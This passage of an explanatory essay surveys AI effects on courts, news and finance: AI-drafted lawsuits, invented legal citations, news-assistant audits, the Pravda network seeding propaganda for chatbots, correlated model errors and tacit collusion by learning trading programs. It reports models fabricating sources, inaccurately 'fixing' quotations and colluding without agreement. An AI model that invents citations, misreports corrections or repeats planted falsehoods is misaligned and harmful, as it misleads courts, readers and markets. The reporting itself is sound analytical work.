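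Shah and Levy found that the dismissal rate across all self-represented cases rose only slightly, from about 60 to 63 per cent. The two findings are compatible, because if one complaint in seven is AI-written and judges dismiss those 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall rate rises by only about one point.

### Did AI cause the increase?

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* accuses Shah and Levy of attributing to AI a rise that has other causes, and of treating poor people as a burden on the courts. It describes their main data as 1,600 filings by self-represented litigants. But lawyers filed many of those complaints, and Shah and Levy use them to check a much larger count of cases.

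Georgetown Law points out that filings began to grow in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. In one of the paper's two data sources, the self-represented share rose from 12.5 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 14.1 per cent in fiscal 2022, but this only returned it to its pre-pandemic level in 2019. By fiscal 2025 it had reached 19.9 per cent, though this source gives higher shares than the other in recent years. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by 3 points a year afterwards.

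Household debt, which reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, is another possible cause. People who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford a lawyer, but they are defendants in those cases, and the growth came from plaintiffs. Hardship could also lead people to sue, for instance over a lost job or a foreclosure, but then a larger share of them would probably be too poor to pay the filing fee. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented filings with a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent. Because filings grew so much, the number with a waiver still rose by roughly 30 per cent, so poorer people do account for part of the increase.

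The last financial crisis gives the debt argument some support. Georgetown Law reads the paper's data as showing a 42 per cent rise in self-represented filings between 2008 and 2012. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* cites official figures showing a rise of nearly 13 per cent from 2007 to 2013. Both increases are much smaller than the one in fiscal 2025, when filings were 79 per cent above the average before ChatGPT.

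The rise in self-representation was concentrated in simple cases, but this is weaker evidence that AI caused it than it first appears. Shah and Levy call a type of case simple if many people already brought it without a lawyer. Anything that made lawyers harder to afford would probably also increase self-representation most in those types.

Weaker federal enforcement may explain some of the growth in 2025. According to Georgetown Law, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions by October of that year, and the Justice Department's civil rights division lost 70 per cent of its lawyers. People who once would have relied on these agencies may have sued for themselves instead. Fiscal 2025 had the largest jump, and neither study rules out this explanation. But the share had already climbed to 14.5 per cent in fiscal 2024, which ended before the government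 changed.

Georgetown Law is right that AI detectors make mistakes and that the published test of Pangram did not cover legal documents. Shah and Levy's sample partly fills that gap, because Pangram wrongly flagged at most one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The sample is weaker evidence about people who write English as a second language, whom other detectors have often wrongly flagged, because it includes too few self-represented litigants. Detectors also miss AI text that somebody has paraphrased, which would make the true share higher than 18 per cent, but none of these errors affect the measured rise in filings.

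Another part of the reply is that self-represented litigants are doing better, and their results have improved modestly. In Shah and Levy's figures, losses fell from 19 to 13 per cent and settlements rose from about 20 to 23 per cent. But dismissals, which usually leave a plaintiff with nothing, also rose, so losses and dismissals together fell only from 79 to 76 per cent. That improvement covers only cases closed within 180 days, and nothing in the data connects it to AI.

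Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that nobody has yet shown whether AI causes lawsuits that would not otherwise have happened. Shah and Levy do not claim to identify a causal effect, although they call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion. The timing, the spread across nearly all states and the Vermont guides make AI a likely major cause, but nobody knows how many of the roughly 18,000 extra cases a year it accounts for.

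### The benefit to people who could not sue before

More lawsuits can be a good thing. In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2025) cites an estimate that Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved every year, though he calls such estimates unreliable. He gives the example of a New York housekeeper whose employers promised her $600 a week and paid her $300. Lawyers charge $292 an hour on average, so one hour with a lawyer would use up nearly all the missing money. A chatbot could tell her that being "stiffed", as she put it, may legally be a breach of contract.

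Nan Zhong, a software manager, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations before suing four universities that had rejected his son. None took the case, so he and his son used AI to draft the complaints. He told Law360 Pulse that AI was a "game changer" for someone who speaks English as a second language. He has persuaded a judge to let part of one suit go ahead.

The number of successful cases can also rise even when the success rate is low. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements reached within 180 days rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter. Some of these plaintiffs probably received money or a decision they would not otherwise have received. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard has value even for people who lose.

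Their opponents bear some of the cost. Lawyers told Futurism that answering a stream of AI-written motions had raised some clients' bills from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands. The lawyers were describing their worst cases, so these figures do not show what is typical.

### Fees, triage and AI for judges

Arbel fears that courts will protect themselves by making cases harder to win. He compares legal rules to a thermostat that judges and legislators turn down when too many cases arrive, for example by demanding stronger evidence at the start or treating more harms as too small to matter. A housekeeper who can finally afford to sue might then no longer have a claim. Hiring more judges would avoid this, but only Congress can create federal judgeships, and it has added few since 1990.

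Higher fees would reduce the number of cases, but they are a poor substitute for the effort of writing. Suppose a court charges $500, which winners cannot recover. A worker with a 90 per cent chance of winning $500 can expect an average of $450 before the fee, so she does not sue. A plaintiff with a 1 per cent chance of winning $275,000 can expect $2,750, so he does. Refunding the fee to winners would be fairer to the worker, but she would still have to find the money first. More than a third of self-represented filings already have a fee waiver, so a higher fee would not deter those plaintiffs unless courts also cut back on waivers.

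A filing fee also doesn't limit the number of motions within a case. Law360 Pulse's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* quotes a Washington state judge who used to see one or two motions from an unrepresented litigant and says such a litigant can now "file 10 motions in 20 minutes". Limits on the number or length of documents would address this more directly, without keeping anyone out of court.

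Triage means sorting cases early so that each gets the attention it needs. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist the main federal judges, or to special procedures. Nearly half the flagged cases ended early, which suggests that courts already screen out many weak claims, but somebody still has to read them. That person can no longer take polished writing as a sign of a serious claim, and may find a real wrong described in a clumsy complaint.

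Courts can also restrict people who repeatedly bring baseless cases. Some states keep lists of these vexatious litigants and may require them to get permission before suing again. According to Law360 Pulse, California has added more than twice as many names so far in 2026 as it did in all of 2022, and Texas has added nearly three times as many as it did that year. These lists don't affect other litigants' rights, but courts can add people only after they have already wasted the court's time.

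Arbel favors giving AI to the courts as well, after careful testing. Some courts are trying it on debt collection cases and routine tasks. In the queue example, raising the judge's capacity from 100 to 110 cases a month would cut the average time from 15 days to 2.5 when 98 cases arrive each month. The gain depends on how much checking the AI's work needs, since a summary that leaves out a litigant's best argument could make her lose the case. Faster decisions might also attract more lawsuits. If ten more people sued each month, the average would return to 15 days, but the court would be hearing ten more cases a month.

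## AI errors in court documents and news answers

A chatbot can put false information into a court file even when nobody means to deceive the court. In 2023, two lawyers in New York cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, an error commonly called hallucination, in a client's injury case against the airline Avianca. They had used ChatGPT for research because their subscription to a legal database covered little federal case law. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the two New York lawyers at first stood by them and supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French legal researcher Damien Charlotin.

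### How a language model invents a source

A language model writes a citation as it writes everything else, by predicting which words are likely to come next. American case citations follow a strict pattern of two names, a volume number, an abbreviated title, a page, a court and a year. The model's training data contains this pattern many thousands of times, but it may contain a particular case only once or twice. One of the invented Avianca cases was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly from the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Each part was plausible because the airline and the court both exist, and the surname appears in a real, unrelated case.

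Training can also reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50 per cent. The Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein told Axios, in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), that the models are "plausibility engines", because developers optimize them for goals such as speed and user satisfaction.

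Letting a model search a database of real cases reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that do this hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

No lawyer knows every past case, so a reader has to look up a citation to find out whether it is real, and hurried readers check a few at most. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark dispute, 14 of the 60 cases cited in one brief did not exist, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). A reader who looked up five of the 60 at random would have had about a 75 per cent chance of finding at least one fake, compared with 8 per cent if the brief had contained only one. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations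 himself. After he filed two more documents with false citations, the judge entered judgment against his client.

### When a judgment repeats the error

Lawyers rely on earlier judgments, so an invented case would be much harder to spot once a court had adopted it. In many American courts, the winning side drafts the order and the judge signs it. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, the husband's lawyer drafted an order that relied on two non-existent cases, and the trial judge signed it. The wife pointed out the fakes on appeal, and in June 2025 the appeal court cancelled the order.

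Judges can also spread an invented case by warning about it. Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his ruling, under a notice not to cite it. UNC Law Library reports that the two main legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, copied the whole text and added links from it to other fake cases. Within days, both had replaced it with an image that had no links and could not be searched. The law firm Kingsley Napley reports that judges have since been advised not to cite invented cases in full. So far the precaution seems to have worked. Other courts have cited Castel's ruling more than 260 times, but only one has mentioned *Varghese*, as a warning.

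### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin's count of cases worldwide rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). It had reached 2,334 by November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). New cases became less frequent during 2026. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. He says the problem is limited and attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

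The American figures support his view that such cases are rare. UNC Law Library found about 720 federal cases in his data up to June 2026. Self-represented litigants account for about 60 per cent of all the American cases in the data. If the same share applies in federal courts, they were responsible for roughly 430 federal cases in three years. In fiscal 2025 alone, self-represented litigants were involved in more than 41,000 new federal cases.

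There is also some evidence that the models have improved. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarizes an analysis, reported by *Nature*, of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The researchers repeated prompts that had exposed 50 known faults in earlier models, and the newest models almost never cited academic work that did not exist. The analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review. Many people use older or cheaper models, so the error may persist after the best models stop making it.

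The fall may shrink as Charlotin finds more cases. His quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. He seems to have found most of the other 254 later. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 is 20 per cent too low, the true figure is 470 and there has been no fall since the first quarter. An undercount that large is less likely now, nearly two months after the quarter ended, but the figures for the last few weeks are certain to be incomplete.

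The database also leaves out errors that never reach a published ruling. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. He therefore misses fakes that their authors withdrew after the other side spotted them, fakes in cases that settled before a ruling, and fakes that nobody noticed. In June 2026, when he had counted 1,058 American cases, Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797.

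The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British list, which reached 100 entries in October. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), he says he was wrong to expect that technology would have largely solved the problem by now. His list includes suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones, so its growth is weak evidence against Charlotin's explanation.

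### Real cases, wrongly described

A fall in invented cases could hide a rise in errors that are harder to notice. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) explains how to catch each kind. A free tool from her organization, the Free Law Project, can check the citations in a brief against a collection of more than 18 million and flag any it cannot find. Someone has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the argument. A lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks what happened to each decision, to find out whether a later court has overturned it. Only a lawyer who knows the client's case is likely to notice that the brief has left out a strong argument.

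Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Good models therefore still make subtle errors, but it is unclear whether these are becoming more common, because nobody seems to have counted them over time. Charlotin's total would be a poor guide to the trend, since judges are more likely to notice a case that doesn't exist than a misleading description of a real one.

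A Louisiana case shows how correcting one error can leave others. A law clerk found invented quotations in a lawyer's draft, and the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to fix them, then filed the result without reading it. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), the judge found seven quotations from earlier rulings that did not appear in those rulings or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000 but granted part of the lawyer's motion.

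### Judges, prosecutors and police

Judges have also issued rulings containing AI errors, and two American federal judges withdrew theirs in July 2025. Henry Wingate of Mississippi had quoted words that did not appear in the state law he was blocking, and the state's lawyers asked him to clarify the order. Julien Neals of New Jersey had attributed invented quotations to real cases, and a defence lawyer wrote to tell him. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published that October, Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity, and Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT. Both judges' chambers had issued the drafts without the usual checks.

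The best-documented error by prosecutors comes from an English extradition case. Sweeting (2026), in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, explains that the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) cited two non-existent cases in June 2025. A junior barrister working for the CPS repeated them in a second document, and nobody noticed when another judge gave permission for the appeal that September. In early February 2026 the same barrister could not find the cases and told the CPS. Shortly afterwards the other side's lawyers also searched for them and raised the matter with the CPS and the court. The CPS said the citations had probably come from AI and that its lawyer had failed to check them. It reviewed 78 of that lawyer's other cases and found no similar problem.

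Sweeting found that the fakes had not affected his judgment, because they came to light before the hearing, but they had been in the court file for eight months. In November *The Guardian* reported that an acting senior prosecutor at the CPS had also cited a fictitious case, according to the Ukrainian site GSMinfo. In the United States, a federal judge said in July that a Justice Department filing had cited a non-existent case and was probably the work of AI, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche reamed by Trump judge after using AI* (2026).

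West Midlands Police made a similar error outside court. In October 2025 the force gave Birmingham's safety advisory group a report on the risks of a football match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. In it, the force said that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, writes that the chief constable told inspectors and MPs that the force had not used AI. Published results were enough to disprove the match, but the inspectors had to interview someone else in the force to learn that it came from a search with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

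The fictitious match did not cause the ban on Maccabi fans, since the group had recommended the ban eight days before it received the report. Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, lists seven other inaccuracies in the report without blaming AI for them. He concludes that confirmation bias shaped the force's advice. The same bias may explain why nobody questioned a match that seemed to fit the police's existing view of the fans.

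### Why invented cases are easy to catch

An invented case is unusually easy to disprove. A citation specifies where to find the case, so a lawyer with a database can check in seconds whether it exists. The other side also has a reason to check, since exposing a fake damages its opponent and may bring in money. In *Flycatcher*, the lawyer who filed the fakes must pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who reported them. These safeguards are weaker if the other side has no lawyer or does not take part.

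Unlike court filings, scientific papers have no opposing side with an incentive to check their citations. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found that 4,046 cited work that did not exist. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the affected papers. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz said that an AI tool had added a fake reference to one of his own papers, and that the reference passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

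The true number is very uncertain. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented references, 36 times what Topaz's team found in just over three years. Yin's collection is similar in size to the team's but also includes papers without peer review. Topaz's team counted a reference as fake only if its title was missing from four large databases.

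Even a motivated opponent can miss AI-written text when it contains no citation to check. In Derbyshire, a police officer used Copilot to write a victim's personal statement and asked for something emotional enough to make the reader cry and bring the longest possible sentence. TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı* reports that this emerged in the defendant's appeal, which failed. The judges said no officer should prepare a statement this way. No database could have shown that the feelings in the statement were not the victim's own. In August 2026, police forces in England and Wales were told to pause some uses of generative AI, including for court statements, according to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026).

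### How often AI assistants get the news wrong

Someone who asks a chatbot about the news is usually the only person who sees the answer, and the next person to ask may get a different one. Errors are therefore discovered mainly when researchers ask several assistants the same questions and check the answers.

The largest such test is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Their journalists rated about 2,700 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion, and found a significant problem in 45 per cent of them. Sourcing was the most common fault, and 31 per cent of answers had serious sourcing problems such as missing or misleading references. Major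 inaccuracies affected 20 per cent. Some answers named Francis as the current pope weeks after he had died.

The 45 per cent figure is therefore more than twice the share of answers with major factual errors. Gemini also raised the average, because 76 per cent of its answers had significant problems, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the other assistants. The questions asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which gave them another way to fail. The raters worked for broadcasters that may lose visitors to AI answers, and nobody applied the same test to ordinary news articles.

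Assistants improved between the BBC's first test, in December 2024, and its part of the 2025 study. BBC journalists found significant problems in 51 per cent of answers in the first and 37 per cent in the second. Companies have since replaced the models tested in both rounds, so neither figure describes today's assistants.

### The Pravda network

An assistant can also repeat a falsehood that someone published for it to find. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year, although few people visit the sites. The group suggested that the intended audience may be AI systems, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM means large language model).

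The articles could reach a chatbot's answers in two ways. A developer might collect them from the web and train a model on them, so that it learns to treat a frequently repeated claim as likely. Or an assistant with a search tool might find one while answering a question and summarize it. Search works faster, and one matching page is enough if nobody else has written about the subject.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim neutrally, then in a way that assumed the claim was true, and finally as someone who wanted help spreading it. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles.

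*LLM Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025), a smaller test of four chatbots by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, found much less repetition of false claims. Only 5 per cent of answers repeated them, and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the information was disputed. The references appeared mainly in answers to questions about obscure claims with little reliable coverage, a gap researchers call a data void.

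The two audits' results are closer on links, which appeared in 12 per cent of NewsGuard's answers, than on how often chatbots repeated false claims. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap, because two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, reported test results in October 2025 that support this explanation. Chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in about a tenth of answers to neutral questions about the war in Ukraine, and in about a quarter of answers to manipulative ones. NewsGuard's result is therefore a poor estimate of what an ordinary user sees.

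Seeding can still do harm when it depends on data voids, because a propagandist can create a void by inventing a story, which will have no reliable coverage at first. A chatbot can avoid repeating the story by declining to answer, but that makes it less useful. In NewsGuard's regular audits, the share of prompts that chatbots declined fell from 31 per cent in August 2024 to zero a year later, as they gained access to web search. Over the same period, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18 to 35 per cent, and the share that corrected one rose from 51 to 65 per cent. The repetition rate had fallen to about 29 per cent by January 2026, according to the marketing site Elite Content Marketer's *ai hallucination statistics*.

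## Many decisions taken with the same few models

If one lawyer cites an invented case, the other side can catch it. But when thousands of investors ask the same chatbot about a company and it misreads the accounts the same way each time, they may all buy the shares, and may take one another's purchases as a sign that the advice was good. This can happen even if the chatbot is more reliable than most human advisers, because its mistakes do not cancel out when many people rely on it.

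### What 100 opinions are worth

Suppose 100 advisers each estimate the value of a share, and a typical estimate is $10 too high or too low. If their errors are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the average of the 100 estimates is typically only $1 out. Errors cancel less when the advisers use the same sources. Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If all the advisers are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, then

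variance of the average = variance of one estimate × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

where n is the number of advisers and the variance is the square of the typical error. For independent advisers, the variance of the average is simply the variance of one estimate divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers who would do as well as the actual group:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

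With 100 advisers and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3.

| Correlation between errors | 10 advisers | 100 advisers | 1,000 advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The effective number never exceeds 1 ÷ ρ, so adding more advisers soon stops helping.

More accurate advisers can make up for some of the overlap in their errors. Suppose the errors of the 100 human advisers have a correlation of 0.1, so their average is typically off by $3.30. If 100 AI advisers each had a typical error of $5, half that of a human, and their errors had a correlation of 0.3, their average would typically be off by only $2.77. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be off by $4.48. In this example, the AI average is less accurate than the human average once the correlation between the AI advisers' errors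 passes about 0.43.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using several companies' models helps only if the models fail in different ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them.

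Part of the overlap may arise because some wrong answers tempt everybody, or because the answer key is wrong and good models are marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. The 60 per cent figure cannot be used as ρ in the formula, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. It does show that a second model is a weaker check than an independent second opinion.

### Copying others and reacting alike

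Traders can all move in the same direction because of herding or a common reaction. A trader who herds ignores what she knows and buys because others are buying. In a common reaction, traders pay no attention to one another but reach the same decision because they use the same model and data.

Economists study herding with a simple laboratory market, which Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino tried on finance professionals in 2009. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Participants trade one after another, and each gets a private clue that is right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose the first two buy. The price rises to 84, the asset's expected value if both had good clues. The third participant has a bad clue, which lowers her own estimate to 70. She should sell, since the price already reflects the first two clues. If she buys because they did, she is herding, and the other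 participants can't learn her clue from her trade.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, by Hansen and Lee (2025) at the Federal Reserve, reports the results of classic herding experiments run on language models. The models made more rational decisions than people and relied mostly on their private information, so the researchers suggest that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. The researchers could still induce the models to herd by explicitly telling them to maximize profit. Herding isn't always a mistake, since following earlier traders can be profitable if they know about an event that the price does not yet reflect.

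Traders can herd less in experiments and still make more correlated errors in real markets, because the experimenters hand out the clues. In a real market, a trader's clue is often her own interpretation of a company report or a news story. If 100 traders give the same report to the same model, they all get the same clue. A test would detect no herding because none of them copies anyone, but the price moves as if 100 people had independently reached the same view.

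The shared mistake can have a trivial cause. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models an irrelevant image before they chose between a safe asset and a risky one. A positive image raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, although the models' stated estimates of the odds hardly changed. A cheerful photograph in a widely read story could push many investors' software towards risk at the same time.

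A similar problem arose with older software in August 2007, when several American hedge funds that chose shares with statistical models lost heavily within a few days, while the market as a whole barely moved. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that one fund had probably sold a large portfolio in a hurry, which hurt the others because their methods had led them to similar holdings.

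According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in Milan on 16 November 2026 that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways. He said a shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt markets more widely. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody yet used generative AI on a large scale for autonomous trading.

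Conventional algorithms have traded on a large scale for years. In 2023 slides, Dou and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that algorithm-based hedge funds accounted for about 27 per cent of investors' share trading. Most such programs were not language models, so the figure is weak evidence of how much trading people now delegate to AI.

### Trading programs that learn not to compete

In a simple example, a share trades at $100 but two investors know it is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and they pay the final price for all of them. If each places the most profitable order given what the other does, each buys 4,000 shares, the price reaches $108 and each gains $16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price stops at $106 and each gains $18,000.

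Each investor is tempted to cheat, because one who buys 4,500 while the other buys 3,000 makes $20,250. But if similar opportunities keep coming, the other can notice that the price rose too far and buy 4,000 in the following rounds. Cheating gains $2,250 once and costs $2,000 for each round of retaliation, so two rounds are enough to deter it. The investors don't need to communicate. Everyone who relies on the price loses information, because the price has moved only half the distance to the true value instead of two-thirds.

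In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested whether programs would discover such restraint by themselves. Their simulated market extends the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model. Informed speculators know what an asset is worth, other traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders but not who placed them. The researchers replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different orders, records the profit from each and gradually favours the most profitable.

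The programs learned to earn more than they would have under competition, without any agreement, communication or intent, and prices became less informative. One of the two ways they did this was by punishing aggressive orders, much as the two investors do. They learned to do so when prices responded weakly to information and there was little unrelated trading. This fails when unrelated trading is heavy, because a jump in the price no longer shows that one of them placed an aggressive order.

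In other conditions, a flaw in learning had a similar effect. Large orders are risky, and a program that loses money on one by bad luck may give it a low score and stop trying it, so it never learns that large orders are profitable on average. If a lucky large order gets too high a score, the program repeats the order and soon corrects the score. Programs that share this bias all come to trade too cautiously, which keeps their profits high.

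Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that the researchers say there was none. This matters for the law, since American courts generally require an agreement before they find a conspiracy to restrain trade, but it does not change the effect on prices. A better reason for doubt is that the simulated speculators face the same game repeatedly with no newcomers. In a real market, an outsider who knew the share was worth $112 could buy aggressively and take the profit the others had left.

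### Stopping the market

American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. European exchanges mostly interrupt trading in individual shares instead. In *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden asked whether AI trading calls for market-wide circuit breakers. The Bank of England is exploring "kill switches" that would stop trading if models went wrong, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

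A pause in trading helps most when falling prices are causing the sales, because it gives people time to look for the reason. It helps less when many models have reacted the same way to the same news, since they may do so again when trading resumes. For the pause to help in that case, somebody would have to use the 15 minutes to check the news independently. A pause would do nothing about quiet collusion, which need not cause a sudden fall.

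Adrian (2026), of the International Monetary Fund, points out that circuit breakers may work less well in private markets and where trading is spread over many venues. He also warns that supervisors may find it hard to detect collusion between AI agents whose strategies change quickly.

### Deposits that move in minutes

Barr's speech also covered ordinary bank customers, who until now have had to order each transfer. According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), he said an AI agent could notice a better interest rate elsewhere, or signs of trouble at the bank, and move the money at once. If many customers used similar agents, a run could unfold within minutes, before the bank could raise cash or regulators could step in.

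Besides the problem of speed, customers who use the same model may all make the same mistake at once. Suppose a false rumour would convince one customer in a hundred. If customers judge it independently, a bank with many customers loses about 1 per cent of its deposits, which it can pay from cash. If they all use the same model and give it the same information, there may instead be a 1 per cent chance that the model treats the rumour as true and moves everybody's money. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the bank cannot survive losing all its deposits at once.

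The damage that agents can do directly depends on the share of deposits they control. The bank in the earlier example of a run kept 20 per cent of its deposits in cash. Agents that controlled 10 per cent of deposits could not exhaust that cash by themselves, though other customers might see the money leaving and withdraw theirs too.

Deposit insurance gives people less reason to flee a weak bank, but it doesn't stop them from looking for higher interest. A customer with $10,000 in an account that pays 0.5 per cent could earn $350 a year more at 4 per cent. Many people never move their money, and banks profit from that. AI agents managing those savings would move them, so a sound bank could lose insured deposits quickly without any panic. It would then have to raise its rates or find more expensive funding. The money would normally end up at other banks, so this would be less dangerous to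 the whole system than a loss of confidence in all banks.

So far there is little sign of this. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and customers' inertia make it unlikely that agents will move deposits out of banks on a large scale any time soon. An agent needs access to the account, permission to make payments and somewhere to send the money, and banks can cap or delay transfers. However, customers' inertia may not last if moving their money takes only a single instruction to an assistant they already use.

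Barr said that large banks already find agents trying to act in customers' accounts and cannot verify who sent them or whether the customer agreed. He named no banks and gave no numbers. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten* cites the research firm Chainalysis, which counted more than 138 million payments by AI systems through x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Most were tiny payments for computing power or access to models. The count shows that AI systems can make payments on a large scale, but it does not measure how many people let them manage their savings.

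CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87 per cent of the contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's latest stability report named AI as a risk. The worries it lists are cyberattacks, complicated financing of AI companies and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint. None of these requires agents to move deposits, so the figure could mislead if read as a measure of concern about that.

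Barr wants banks to authenticate agents strictly, verify the customer's consent to each action and set technical limits on what an agent can do. Asking for consent each time would slow a bank run, because customers would answer at different times and some would refuse. It would also make agents much less convenient. A customer who has told her agent to keep her savings wherever they earn most may feel she has already consented.

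### Judges who use the same assistant

Appeal courts often use panels of three judges so that one judge's mistake does not decide the case. That safeguard fails if all three adopt the view in the same AI summary. An appeal also becomes a weaker check when the trial judge used the same model.

An experiment by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran suggests that a model's errors would differ from a human judge's. In *Judge AI* (2025), they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges had responded more to how sympathetic the defendant seemed than to precedent, while GPT-4o followed precedent regardless.

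Many people would call that an improvement, because the law is supposed to treat similar cases alike, whichever judge hears them. But disagreement between judges is also useful. The US Supreme Court often takes a case because lower courts have answered the same question differently, and their rulings set out the arguments for each side. If a shared model led every court to the same doubtful answer, the Supreme Court would have less evidence that the question was hard.

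### The majority's way of knowing

Public debate can lose variety even when every answer is accurate. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave many language models requests with no single right answer. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group were versions of "time is a weaver".

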